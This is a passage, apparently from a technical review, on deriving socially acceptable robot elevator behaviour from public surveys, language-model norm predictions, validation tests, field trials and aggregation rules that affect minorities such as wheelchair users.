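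Freedman and colleagues used a simpler model, without a vote, to match kidney donors with patients. Their respondents compared eight simplified types of patient, and the researchers gave each type *i* a weight *w*ᵢ. The probability that a random person prefers type *i* to type *j* is *w*ᵢ/(*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ). The matching program first finds the outcomes that save the most patients. If there are several, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight.

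Noothigattu and colleagues object to adding up these weights. If 90% of people prefer saving a young patient to saving an old one, the young patient's weight is nine times as large, but nobody said that saving the young patient is nine times as valuable. If the weights are 9 for a young patient, 4 for a middle-aged one and 1 for an old one, the program would save a young and an old patient (10) over two middle-aged ones (8). Respondents may well disagree with that choice, since they only compared individuals.

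The Moral Machine system avoids this problem when it chooses between outcomes, because visitors compared whole outcomes and only the order of the scores matters. It has a similar problem one step earlier, when it averages the visitors' weights, because the average depends on how large each visitor's weights are. A robot designer should also be careful about adding up survey scores, for example to compare two policies over a week of deliveries.

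### Asking a language model instead

A utility model can use only the conditions its designer listed, whereas a language model can read a description of a person on crutches with a crying child and estimate what people would say. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) presents the best evidence for doing this. The study combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing or talking on the phone, with 15 settings, including an elevator. 555 Americans rated samples of these combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each combination. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any participant's own ratings. In a repeat with other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of participants,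 GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models, because they had to estimate the average while participants gave their own ratings. Someone who thinks it is fine to cry on a bus may know that others disagree. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings are estimates of a shared standard, which is probably true of some and not others. The models also made large mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so taking the majority answer from several of them would not remove the errors.

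These were also judgments about people. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) repeated three studies of robots, using GPT-4 and four weaker models in place of people. In one study, people had watched 16 videos of a robot, for instance dropping a box or driving between two people talking, and had rated six possible responses, such as apologising or asking for help. GPT-4 read descriptions of the videos, and its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with people's. The correlation was 0.83 when it judged how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were. But it predicted poorly how these judgments change when a robot does something instead of a person, with correlations of 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise.

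The 0.82 is less useful to a designer than it looks. Wachowiak and colleagues calculated a correlation for each response across the situations, which shows whether GPT-4 rates an apology, for example, higher in situations where it is more fitting. But a robot has to choose between responses, such as an apology and an explanation, in a single situation. GPT-4 rated two responses, saying what is happening and saying what the robot will do next, 1.8 points too high on average on a five-point scale. An error like this hardly affects the correlations, but it could make those two responses the highest rated in almost every situation.

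A designer can correct such errors by adding the language model's rating *m*(*a*, *s*) to the utility model as one more feature:

μ(*a*, *s*) = α(*a*) + Σⱼ β(*a*, *s*ⱼ) + λ*m*(*a*, *s*)

If the language model overrates an action by the same amount in every situation, the starting score α(*a*) corrects for it. The survey answers determine λ, which will be near zero if the model's ratings don't help.

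Language models do much worse when scenes differ only in small details. Doğan and colleagues tested five on MANNERS-DB+, which extends the living-room dataset of Tjomsland and colleagues from 750 scenes to 3,000, with three kinds of robot and nine actions. The models read a list of facts about each scene, such as how many people were there and whether music was playing. GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.34, GPT-4o-mini's at 0.26, Flan-T5's at 0.25 and the two Llama 3.1 models' at 0.20 and 0.15. A small neural network trained on human ratings of other scenes reached 0.42. Some of the difference from the everyday-norms study is probably noise, since only about three people rated each scene, compared with about 40 for each everyday combination. The task is also harder, because the models have to tell similar living-room scenes apart rather than recognise, for example, that people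 shouldn't fight in church.

A robot also has to work out what is happening from its cameras. GPT-4 with vision described only half of Wachowiak and colleagues' videos correctly, and its average correlation with people fell to 0.57. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports that a later system correctly handled 14 of 17 cases that depended on how close people stood. It correctly described the behaviour in only 65 of 108 clips about where people were looking, though it often chose a suitable action anyway.

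Two studies from 2026 tested models on pictures. *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 simulated images of a robot in a home and five office spaces. Scores from three small models, from Qwen, LLaVA and DeepSeek, correlated with people's ratings at 0.22, −0.16 and 0.05, compared with 0.55 for a network the researchers had trained on such images. The models' typical errors were only slightly larger than the network's, about 0.85 points against 0.78 on a five-point scale. A model can keep its errors this small by giving nearly everything a middling score, but such scores don't help a robot choose between actions. The three models have at most three billion parameters each, so the result is weak evidence of how leading models would perform.

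Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Robots in the City*, used the larger Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-26B. They made 18 images of Seoul streets by day and night, with a delivery robot, a humanoid or no robot, and asked which of two images looked safer. Each model answered as 500 different invented people, and 25 real people did the same task. The table shows how often each group chose the first option, using only invented people who matched the real ones in age and gender:

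| Choice | People | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot over no robot | 59% | 53% | 48% |
| Humanoid over no robot | 28% | 13% | 37% |
| Humanoid over delivery robot | 24% | 4% | 7% |

Both models correctly predicted that people would choose robots more often at night, but Gemma greatly exaggerated the effect for the humanoid. Gemma chose the humanoid over an empty street 8% of the time by day and 65% at night, while people chose it 19% and 37% of the time. A designer who relied on Gemma would conclude that most people feel safer with a humanoid on a dark street, when most of these respondents didn't. The human figures are rough because there were 25 respondents, but the gap between them and Gemma's is large.

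Both models almost never chose the humanoid over the delivery robot, although people did in a quarter of their answers. This fits the warning in *InterSocialBench* that a model may miss the variety of people's responses. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) adds that language models are sensitive to the wording of the question and have difficulty predicting individuals. A designer therefore shouldn't use simulated respondents to estimate how large a minority objects to an action.

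Finding the actions to list in a survey is a separate problem. *NoRA* (2026) gave 12 systems video clips and asked them to propose reasonable next actions instead of choosing from a list. The systems often proposed plausible actions but consistently struggled to produce the full range. They can help write the list, but the designer still needs a pilot to find the actions they missed.

### Testing on whole families of situations

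Whichever method the designer uses, the only good test is whether it can predict answers left out of its training data. Designers usually set aside a random fifth of the data. If they set aside a fifth of the rankings, most test situations also appear in the training data, and the test mainly shows whether new respondents resemble the old ones. Setting aside a fifth of the situations is better, but the test is still too easy because most test situations closely resemble ones in the training data. With six three-level conditions, every situation has 12 neighbours that differ from it in one condition, and on average 9.6 of them remain in the training data.

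A robot that moves to a new ward doesn't have such close neighbours. The designer should therefore set aside whole families of situations, such as every situation with a wheelchair user inside the elevator. That removes 3⁴ = 81 of the 729 situations, and testing the model on them shows whether the conditions interact in a way it can't predict. The designer then puts that family back, sets aside another and repeats the test.

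A harder test is to set aside every situation involving a wheelchair user. A model with a separate shift for wheelchairs then has no data to estimate that shift. It can make a prediction only if the designer describes people by more general features, such as whether they can take the stairs, or adds a language model's ratings. This is the right test for a robot that will meet people on crutches when the survey didn't ask about them.

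Published tests are often easier than handling a situation nobody was asked about, because the test scenes resemble the training scenes. Karpinski and colleagues split the images within each of their six spaces, so their network was trained on other images of the same hallway or meeting room. Its result of 0.55 doesn't show how well it would do in a building it had never seen. Doğan and colleagues kept all ratings of an image on the same side of the split, which stops a model from memorizing a scene, but the test scenes were still similar living rooms.

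Language models may also have been trained on the survey results. Wachowiak and colleagues ran one of their tests before the human data were public. For another, they reworded the descriptions, and GPT-4's average correlation fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. A designer can guard against this problem by testing the model on new answers before publishing them.

The score should reflect what the robot will do. The share of test situations in which the predicted winner matches the surveyed one, together with how many people find the predicted action unacceptable when it doesn't, is more informative than correlations or average errors. The model should at least beat a policy that always takes the most popular action overall. The practical maximum is how often two halves of the respondents pick the same winner, because no model can predict a winner that changes with the sample. The score is imprecise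 when there are few test situations; if the model is right in 15 of 20, the 95% interval runs from 51% to 91%.

### When to ask or defer

The designer can also use the test results to decide when the robot should trust a prediction. Suppose the model predicts the winners in 40 test situations. It is right in 19 of the 20 where it gives the top action a lead of more than 20 percentage points, and in 11 of the 20 where the lead is smaller. The robot could then act on predictions with the larger leads and ask the person about the rest, provided the person can answer and all the likely actions are at least tolerable.

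The robot should check whether respondents ever saw the current combination of conditions, as well as how large the predicted lead is. The utility model that had no answers about a wheelchair user inside the elevator predicted a 73% preference for dialogue, and it was wrong. If respondents never saw the combination and a mistake could leave someone stranded or hurt, the robot should call a human operator however confident the prediction is.

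Agreement between language models is weak evidence that their prediction is correct, because they share mistakes. Agreement between a language model and a utility model built from the survey is stronger evidence. A language model is also not necessarily reliable where people agree with one another. In the test by Doğan and colleagues, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.35 in scenes where ratings were similar and 0.32 where they varied.

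Each question or call from the robot takes somebody's time, so the designer should make them less frequent by adding survey questions, starting with situations that are both common and uncertain. If the robot meets people on crutches twice a day, 385 rankings of that situation will probably help more than a better model of the other 729 situations.

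## What the answers leave out and whether they hold up

People's answers might be a poor guide to what the robot should do, even if a designer could predict them perfectly. A ranking doesn't record how much someone cares about the result or why they answered as they did. Respondents may picture different packages, give another answer next week, or react differently with a real robot beside them. The designer can test for each of these problems, and most of the tests require few resources.

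### How much people care

Suppose ten people are asked whether a robot delivering routine mail should take the elevator first or yield to wheelchair users, in a building where only one elevator fits a wheelchair. Seven want the robot to go first because they would get their mail a minute sooner. The other three use wheelchairs and want it to yield, because otherwise they wait five minutes for the elevator to come back. Going first wins by seven to three. But it makes the three wheelchair users wait 15 more minutes in total and saves the other seven people only seven minutes, so the majority's choice is worse overall if waiting time is a fair measure of what each person loses.

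Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a similar example about a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training the chatbot on everyone's choices therefore makes it mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very bad for the students who need the money.

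Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank the options by average benefit using only people's choices between pairs, even with an unlimited number of them. Someone who would lose a minute and someone who would be stranded give the same answer, so their choices don't record how much is at stake for each of them.

They also prove that the Borda order can be wrong even when a majority prefers the more beneficial option in every pair. In Profile 2 from the section on aggregation rules, Borda picks dialogue although a majority prefers yielding over every other option. If that majority cares a lot and the others hardly mind, yielding also has the highest average benefit.

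The designer can ask people directly how much they care. It is useful to ask how many minutes they would wait to stop the robot from doing something, since minutes vary less in meaning than points on a scale. But people can exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. So it is safer to use these answers to find situations that need a closer look than to add them up. If three people would wait ten minutes to stop the robot from going first, the designer should talk to them before programming the robot.

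### The reasons behind the answers

The 2012 survey by Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos used a web platform called N-Reasons and required respondents to give a reason for every yes, no or neutral answer. How much autonomy they would accept in military and eldercare robots depended on matters of principle and on what the robot was for, as well as on how well they expected it to work. For example, the most popular reasons about lethally armed autonomous aircraft were all against developing them, on the grounds that a human should be responsible for killing.

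The survey also included a version of the trolley problem with a driverless train, which could turn onto a side track and kill one person instead of five. Only 37% of respondents said it should turn, whereas about 90% had said yes in an earlier study with a human decision-maker. This gap is hard to interpret because many respondents rejected the dilemma and wrote that the train should stop. They gave this reason for both "no" and "neutral" answers, so the count of "no" answers included people who hadn't expressed a view about killing one to save five.

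Other respondents blamed the people on the tracks. Whether they wanted the train to turn depended partly on which victims they considered innocent. In a separate survey about a human decision-maker, none of the popular reasons involved blaming the victims, although 36 of the 73 participants chose a "yes" reason that also relied on an assumption that removed the dilemma. The research group suggests that automating a decision may shift blame onto bystanders, but this is tentative because the two surveys had different participants and asked different questions alongside the dilemma.

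The answers that reject the dilemma matter more for an elevator survey. If many people rank doing nothing first because "the robot should have booked its own elevator", they are pointing to an action missing from the list, not endorsing a robot that stands silently in the hall.

Reading hundreds of comments is slow, and N-Reasons reduces the work by letting people vote for existing reasons. Over several years, 826 people took the survey, but only 112 of the reasons about the train got a vote from anyone but their author. But participants, usually in groups of about 50, saw the earlier reasons and their vote counts, so a popular reason could attract votes just by being popular. A designer can avoid this by collecting each person's ranking and reason first, then showing them other people's reasons and letting them revise the ranking. Comparing the two rankings shows how much other people's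 reasons changed the first one.

Asking people for a reason can change their answer. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about who should receive a donated kidney. Two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents matter when the interviewers asked them why. A third said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. For a policy that a robot will follow for years, the answer people give after thinking is probably better, though some people may just be switching to whatever is easiest to justify.

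### Facts the scenario doesn't state

The participant who used working hours to judge quality of life was filling in a fact that the description left out. Respondents to a robot survey do this too, and they may each fill in something different. Here is an invented example. Ten people rank three actions for a robot with an urgent parcel, but the scenario doesn't mention what is in it:

| What they imagine | People | Ranking | Points for yielding (Y) | Points for dialogue (D) | Points for insisting (I) |
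|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office mail | 6 | Y > D > I | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Medicine | 4 | I > D > Y | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | | 12 | 10 | 8 |

Yielding wins under the Borda count, with 12 points, and under plurality and Copeland's rule. The robot will therefore yield even when it is carrying medicine, although everyone who imagined medicine ranked yielding last. The ten people may not disagree about anything, because all of them might have wanted the robot to insist if the scenario had mentioned medicine.

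*Hidden context* is a fact like this one, which affects the answers but doesn't appear in the scenario. A Bradley–Terry model puts actions in Borda order when people disagree, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does the same when hidden context affects their answers. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of answers that prefer action *a* to action *b*, whatever the respondents had in mind. With *m* actions, the learned scores put the actions in the same order as

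BC(*a*) = (1/*m*) Σ_b *p*(*a*, *b*)

where *p*(*a*, *a*) counts as one half. In the example, yielding gets (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57, dialogue gets 0.50 and insisting gets 0.43, which is the order in the table. A designer who trains a model instead of counting votes will therefore get the same yielding robot. More respondents won't help either, if 60% of them keep imagining office mail.

The designer's choice should depend on whether the robot has information about a parcel's contents. If the delivery order lists them, the survey should have separate scenarios for mail and medicine, and the policy should have separate entries. If the robot has no such information, the designer should tell respondents this and how often each kind of parcel occurs. If only one parcel in 20 contains medicine, for example, the 40% of respondents who imagined medicine had too much influence. Respondents who know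 the true figure can decide whether the risk is worth planning for.

The design team can find hidden facts it hasn't thought of by asking people after each ranking what they assumed about the package, the person and the robot. It can then test a suspected fact by telling it to randomly chosen respondents. Suppose 95% of those told that the package is office mail prefer yielding to insisting, and 5% of those told that it is medicine do. If 60% of the respondents who aren't told the contents prefer yielding, then roughly (60 − 5)/(95 − 5) = 61% of all the respondents who aren't told were probably thinking of something like office mail.

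Pictures can create hidden context as well as remove it. When Han and colleagues generated pictures of household dilemmas, they banned any deadline, hazard, person or hidden fact that the written case didn't imply. They also required people to look their stated age and didn't allow the conflict to depend on viewers reading text. These are good rules for an elevator survey, but they only stop the picture from adding facts, and a faithful picture of a parcel still doesn't show what is inside.

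Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a statistical test for hidden context. Instead of one score for each action, their model estimates an average μ(*a*) and a spread σ(*a*), so that the share of people who prefer *a* to *b* is

Φ((μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)) / √(σ(*a*)² + σ(*b*)²))

The model then calculates how much of the total variation in scores comes from differences between the actions themselves:

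*r*² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of σ²)

A low *r*² suggests that something unstated is affecting the answers. As a rough illustration, we can treat the points in the parcel example as scores. The averages are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Yielding and insisting each have a variance of 0.96, and dialogue has none. Together, these give an *r*² of 0.04. The people who imagined office mail all agree, so *r*² among them is 1.

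The researchers tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers. Some people were told to prefer the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the model had no information about which instruction applied. In one version, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. The method therefore detected that something was missing, but it can't identify what. Disagreement about values lowers *r*² in the same way, so the designer still has to ask people.

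A designer who can't find the cause can avoid actions whose scores might be very low. In the chatbot test, one version of the model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 32.1% of the time, and this approach reduced that to 13.4% without making the model less accurate on ordinary questions. In the parcel case, the same approach favours dialogue, which everyone ranks second.

### Whether people would give the same answer again

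Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six questions appeared in every session, three designed to be easy and three to be divisive. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their details so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated questions.

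In the larger of their two studies, 52 of the 82 people they recruited answered enough questions to count. The table shows how far these 52 agreed with one another and how often, on average, each of them gave their own more common answer:

| Repeated question | Answers for the more popular patient | Participant's own usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
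| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Divisive 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Divisive 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Divisive 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The figures for the divisive questions are less reassuring than they look, because even someone who answers by coin flip will give one of the two answers at least half the time. A person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Only five of the 52 people were consistent on all six questions.

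Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answer the same question differently at different times. On the divisive questions, people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (on one question, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). They also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to factors such as years of life gained, and found that people were less consistent when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. This suggests that people switch mainly when they find the choice close.

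Random switching between answers shouldn't greatly affect a policy based on a large group. If 60% of people really prefer dialogue to yielding and everyone gives the wrong answer 14% of the time, 57.2% will choose dialogue (0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14). Dialogue's lead shrinks from 20 points to about 14, but it still wins. Switching matters more for a robot that learns one user's preferences from a single session, because it may learn an answer that the user would have reversed the next day.

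The problem is worse if people change in a consistent direction. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a bigger version of the kidney study and analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the patients differed in more conflicting ways. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Some people began to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random.

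Keswani and colleagues suggest that when people's answers change, a system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or wandering attention. This is sensible, but the answers alone don't show which kind of change has occurred. Someone who considers fewer facts in the fifth session may have worked out what matters or may be tired of answering 60 questions about kidneys. Two thirds of the people who passed the attention checks completed fewer than three sessions, so the 404 participants may be unusually patient.

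Choices about kidneys are also very different from choices about elevators. People may think harder when a life is at stake, or they may find it easier to be consistent about good manners. When *InterSocialBench* repeated questions, fewer than half the participants made the same first choice twice. This suggests that everyday preferences are not very stable, although those participants had many more actions to choose from.

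The designer can check this by inviting about 100 respondents back after two weeks to rank a few of the same situations, with the actions in a different order. If individuals switch but the same action wins, the policy can stay as it is. If the winner changes, the designer should ask those who switched whether they learned something, thought of a new reason or just found the choice close. The designer should not discard everyone who switched, because people torn between two actions give useful information about both.

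### From described encounters to real ones

Stable answers may still predict poorly what happens at the elevator. Respondents say what a robot should do, but when the robot asks someone to let it go first, that person also has to decide whether to agree. Someone may think it reasonable for a robot with an urgent package to ask, yet refuse when they are the one holding the shopping.

Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, studied this decision online with 335 people. Participants imagined that they were in a hurry, had heavy shopping and lived in a high-rise building with one small elevator. They watched a delivery robot arrive and decided who should go first. If they were polite and let the robot go first, they actually had to wait in front of the screen for 30 seconds.

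Depending on the group, 34% to 48% of people let the robot go first when it didn't ask, and 50% to 83% did when it asked. In the 83% group, people had read that the robot was programmed to be dominant, and it then asked them, "Would you please let me go first?" A request seems to help, but everyone saw the silent robot before the one that spoke, so some may just have become more generous the second time. People who expected a dominant robot may also have thought it would go first whatever they chose.

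People rated the polite request as more acceptable than the command "Let me go first!", but Babel and colleagues found no significant difference in how many gave way. Politeness may still affect compliance. More people gave way to the polite robot in all three comparisons, by nearly 20 percentage points in two of them. With fewer than 60 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

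Participants also often let the robot go first even though they rated its behaviour poorly, and those who wanted to go first were much more annoyed when it went anyway. In three of the groups, about 20% more of the participants said they would give way to a human courier who behaved the same way than to the robot. Babel and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people were reluctant to help a robot whose task competed with their own, even when the robot's was more urgent. Respondents in the elevator pilot, by contrast, gave urgency a lot of weight when they judged what the robot should do.

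Participants saw the robot only on a screen. Babel and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which people rated a robot about as acceptable and polite online as they did in a laboratory, but they warn that a real robot's size, weight and speed may still affect whether people give way. The same spoken request can also come across differently depending on whether the robot stops half a metre or two metres from the doors.

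A series of studies at Naver Labs Europe comes closer to testing whether people's answers about elevators hold up in person. In *Exploring Machine-Like Behaviors for Socially Acceptable Robot Navigation in Elevators*, Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues (2022) watched how people use elevators and then ran an online survey. Respondents preferred the robot to behave like a machine instead of copying people, and they didn't expect it to follow people's rules about who goes first or where to stand.

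Gallo, Bioche and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Integration of Human-Like and Machine-Like Robot Behaviors*, then had people share an elevator with a robot in person. A hidden operator controlled the robot, a method called Wizard-of-Oz. According to *Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Naver Labs Europe's overview of the project, part of the online result also held here. People liked the robot to have a fixed waiting place because they could see it and knew what to expect. But a fixed place didn't suit every situation, so they preferred a mixture of machine-like and flexible behaviour. They also wanted the robot to make its intentions clear in good time, especially if it was going to go first.

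When the researchers later tried a robot that chose its own waiting place, people could often tell from its position and movement whether it was going to yield. But some people mistook a slight turn or a safety pause for giving way, and went first. A survey respondent who reads "the robot goes first" never sees the robot turn or pause, so the survey can't reveal this problem.

The overview gives no counts, and the researchers changed the robot's behaviour between stages, so their results don't show what share of online answers would change in person. The results do suggest that people's general attitude carried over fairly well and that the problems came from details the online survey hadn't covered.

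People can also fail to notice the difference between a signal and no signal. For *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018), researchers built a hallway 1.85 metres wide and had people walk towards a robot with LED turn signals. The robot always turned left, too late for people to avoid a conflict unless they understood the signal, and the participants didn't. A written scenario would have seemed clear to them, because the words "the robot signals that it will turn left" explain what the signal means.

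Naver Labs Europe had more success with larger gestures. Its robot yielded by moving slowly backwards with pulsing blue lights, and claimed priority by moving slowly forwards with an alert sound and a blue light showing its direction. Most participants understood both signals. They considered yielding polite and claiming priority more aggressive, and thought the robot should claim priority only in urgent cases. This fits the pilot's finding that urgency matters, and these participants had seen a robot claim priority.

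Another test used a delivery robot whose path was blocked in an airport-like setting. The robot began with soft beeps and subtle lights, then moved to make its intention clearer and displayed a short message. Sound combined with text worked best. People were more willing to step aside than to move an object someone else had left there. A survey that describes both requests as "the robot asks for help" would miss this difference.

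### A trial before the robot works alone

The designer should therefore treat the survey's policy as a first version and try it out in the building. A careful trial has three stages:

1. The robot travels with a human operator and records which situation it thinks it is in and what it would do. Someone checks these records against the video.
2. Recruited participants meet the robot at the elevator while an operator stands by with a stop button.
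3. The robot works during normal hours with somebody watching, first for a few days and then for several weeks.

Stage 2 must include the people mistakes would affect most. As with the survey, the designer should directly recruit wheelchair users and people who use crutches, have poor sight or hearing, or don't speak the robot's language well. Staff should take part because they will meet the robot every day, and first-time visitors should too because they won't know what it usually does.

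For each encounter, the trial should record:

- whether the robot identified the situation correctly
- what the person thought it was about to do
- who went first, and whether either of them hesitated or backed away
- how long the person and the package waited
- whether the person found the action acceptable, and how strongly they felt about it

Everyone's waiting time matters, including that of people who never speak to the robot. In a computer simulation of hospital deliveries, *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) compared human porters alone with porters helped by two robots that used the same elevators. The average wait ranged from 0.24 to 3.84 minutes without robots and from 0.33 to 6.55 minutes with them, depending on the number and speed of the elevators. In one single-elevator case, the robots made deliveries less late, but service was still unacceptable.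 A trial that measured only deliveries could make this look like a success because it would leave out everyone else's wait.

Asking people right after the encounter captures reactions they would later forget, but it misses how they react once the novelty wears off, so the designer should ask the same staff again after several weeks. If they ranked the actions before the trial, they can rank them again afterwards to show how experience with the robot changed their answers.

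The runner-up is also worth testing. If dialogue narrowly beat yielding in the survey, the robot can use dialogue one week and yielding the next. Switching at every encounter would give a cleaner comparison, but people couldn't learn what to expect from the robot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in acceptability from 80% to 70%, the designer needs about 290 different people for each policy.

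Rare accidents are harder to rule out. If nobody is hurt or stranded in 300 independent encounters, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a robot that takes the elevator 50 times a day would cause one incident every two days. A trial without incidents therefore doesn't prove that the robot is safe, and the designer has to rely on engineering and safety tests for these risks.

Before the trial starts, the designer should write down which results will lead to which changes:

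| What the trial shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| The robot often misidentifies the situation | the sensors or software, before judging the policy |
| People misunderstand what the robot is about to do | its words, position or movement |
| People accept the action but it takes too long | how long the robot waits for a reply, and what it does next |
| People understand the action and many find it unacceptable | the action, starting with the next one in the group's ranking |
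| One group does most of the waiting or objecting | the policy in the situations that affect that group |
| Someone is hurt or left stranded | stop the trial until the cause is clear |

The order of these checks matters. Suppose the robot opens a dialogue and 40% of people say they disliked it. If most of them thought it was ordering them out of the elevator, the designer should change the wording before giving up on dialogue. *Human-facility interaction improving people's understanding of service robots and elevators* describes another possible fix, which uses voice announcements and light signals at the elevator to inform people waiting there with a robot. If people understood the robot's question and still disliked it, a clearer announcement won't help.

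The designer also shouldn't keep an action just because people go along with it, since someone may step out of an elevator only because a large machine is blocking the door. The designer shouldn't set aside a survey of 400 people over one angry complaint either, unless the complaint reveals a harm that the survey never mentioned, such as the robot asking a question that a passenger can't hear. In that case, the designer should fix the problem at once, add the situation to the next survey, and include people with hearing loss among the respondents.

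## Whether popular preference should decide

Suppose a robot with an urgent package finds a wheelchair user inside a building's only elevator, and it can either ask the person to leave or yield. Researchers survey 100 people about what it should do. The respondents are a fair sample of the public, know what the robot is carrying, and give the same answers two weeks later. Seventy want the robot to ask the person to leave. Two of the 100 use a wheelchair, and both want it to yield. With only two actions, every common aggregation rule selects the majority's choice, but it is still unclear whether the designer should follow it.

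### The case for following the majority

The main argument for doing what the 70 want is that the designer has nothing better to go on. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a concession from earlier work on fairness in machine learning that, without true ethical principles, a system must use an "approximation as agreed upon by society". The robot has to act before the doors close, even if nobody has settled the principles. Noothigattu and colleagues also see their system as a foundation to which designers could later add ethical and legal principles.

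They also quote Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, who suggest in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* that a combined view may be morally better than any one person's because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" cancel out. If a question has a right answer and each of 101 people independently finds it 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each person finds it only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Mistakes cancel only if people make different ones. Most respondents can take the stairs and may never have thought about depending on an elevator, so the 70 could all be making the same mistake, and surveying another thousand people like them wouldn't correct it.

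Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that anyone who claims a crowd gets better results needs a standard of "better". The standard can't be the crowd's own view, so the designer must already hold some ethical view. This is a fair point, but the view needn't be complete. A designer who is sure that a robot shouldn't strand anyone, but unsure about almost everything else, can check whether the crowd gets the clear cases right before trusting it on the others.

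Noothigattu and colleagues put technical solutions and the law before voting, so they can answer critics who imagine a car consulting a poll for every decision. But a robot at an elevator can nearly always wait, so their approach, applied strictly, would not call for a vote there. Elevator surveys rely on a looser version, in which the public chooses among the actions that safety and the law allow. This version is harder to defend.

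### A preference is not a justification

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) discusses a model of how Moral Machine visitors make decisions. The model assumes that visitors maximise utility, and estimates how much utility they attach to saving, for instance, a young person rather than an old one. The paper argues that this is not what classical utilitarians mean by utility when they say that the right action maximises total utility. They mean something valuable in itself, such as happiness, while the model measures only what people prefer. A machine that followed the model's estimates would therefore not necessarily act ethically by utilitarian standards.

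The same objection applies at the elevator. Saying that 70 people in a survey preferred it doesn't explain why the wheelchair user should get out, though saying that a surgeon upstairs is waiting for this blood might.

People's preferences often reflect reasons, and the designer can ask the 70 for theirs. But the designer then has to judge whether those reasons are good, since the count shows only how many people found them convincing.

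### What happens to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study what happens to minorities when the 2017 voting system averages everyone's lists of weights. They imagine a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group holding the same weights and all the lists having the same overall length. Let α be the minority's share of the population and φ the angle between the two groups' lists. The groups then disagree on φ/180° of choices. The averaged list lies at an angle ψ from the majority's, where

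tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

and the minority gets its way in a share ψ/φ of the disputes. This gives the following results when everyone answers honestly:

| Choices on which the groups agree | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 2% minority |
|---|---|---|
| two thirds | 28% | 1.7% |
| half | 26% | 1.3% |
| one sixth | 13% | 0.4% |

The minority always wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. Strategic answers make this worse, because the majority can exaggerate in the other direction until the average matches its true preferences, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the groups reach a stable point, where neither can gain by changing its answers. For a 30% minority, such a point exists if the groups agree on more than about 14% of choices.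 People who share an elevator might answer strategically, though paid strangers are unlikely to.

Averaging still gives the minority more influence than an ordinary vote does. If the designer follows the majority in each situation, a minority like this one wins no disputes. Feffer and colleagues find that it also wins none under a rule that takes the median of each weight. They also consider choosing one person at random and doing what that person wants. A 30% minority then wins 30% of disputes, and nobody has a reason to lie. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person chosen.

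Even a proportional share is not enough for wheelchair users, because someone who can't use the stairs needs the elevator every time. If wheelchair users make up 2% of the population and nobody else takes their side, they would get to stay in the elevator one time in 50. A proportional share suits things people can take turns with, such as the music a robot plays in a lobby.

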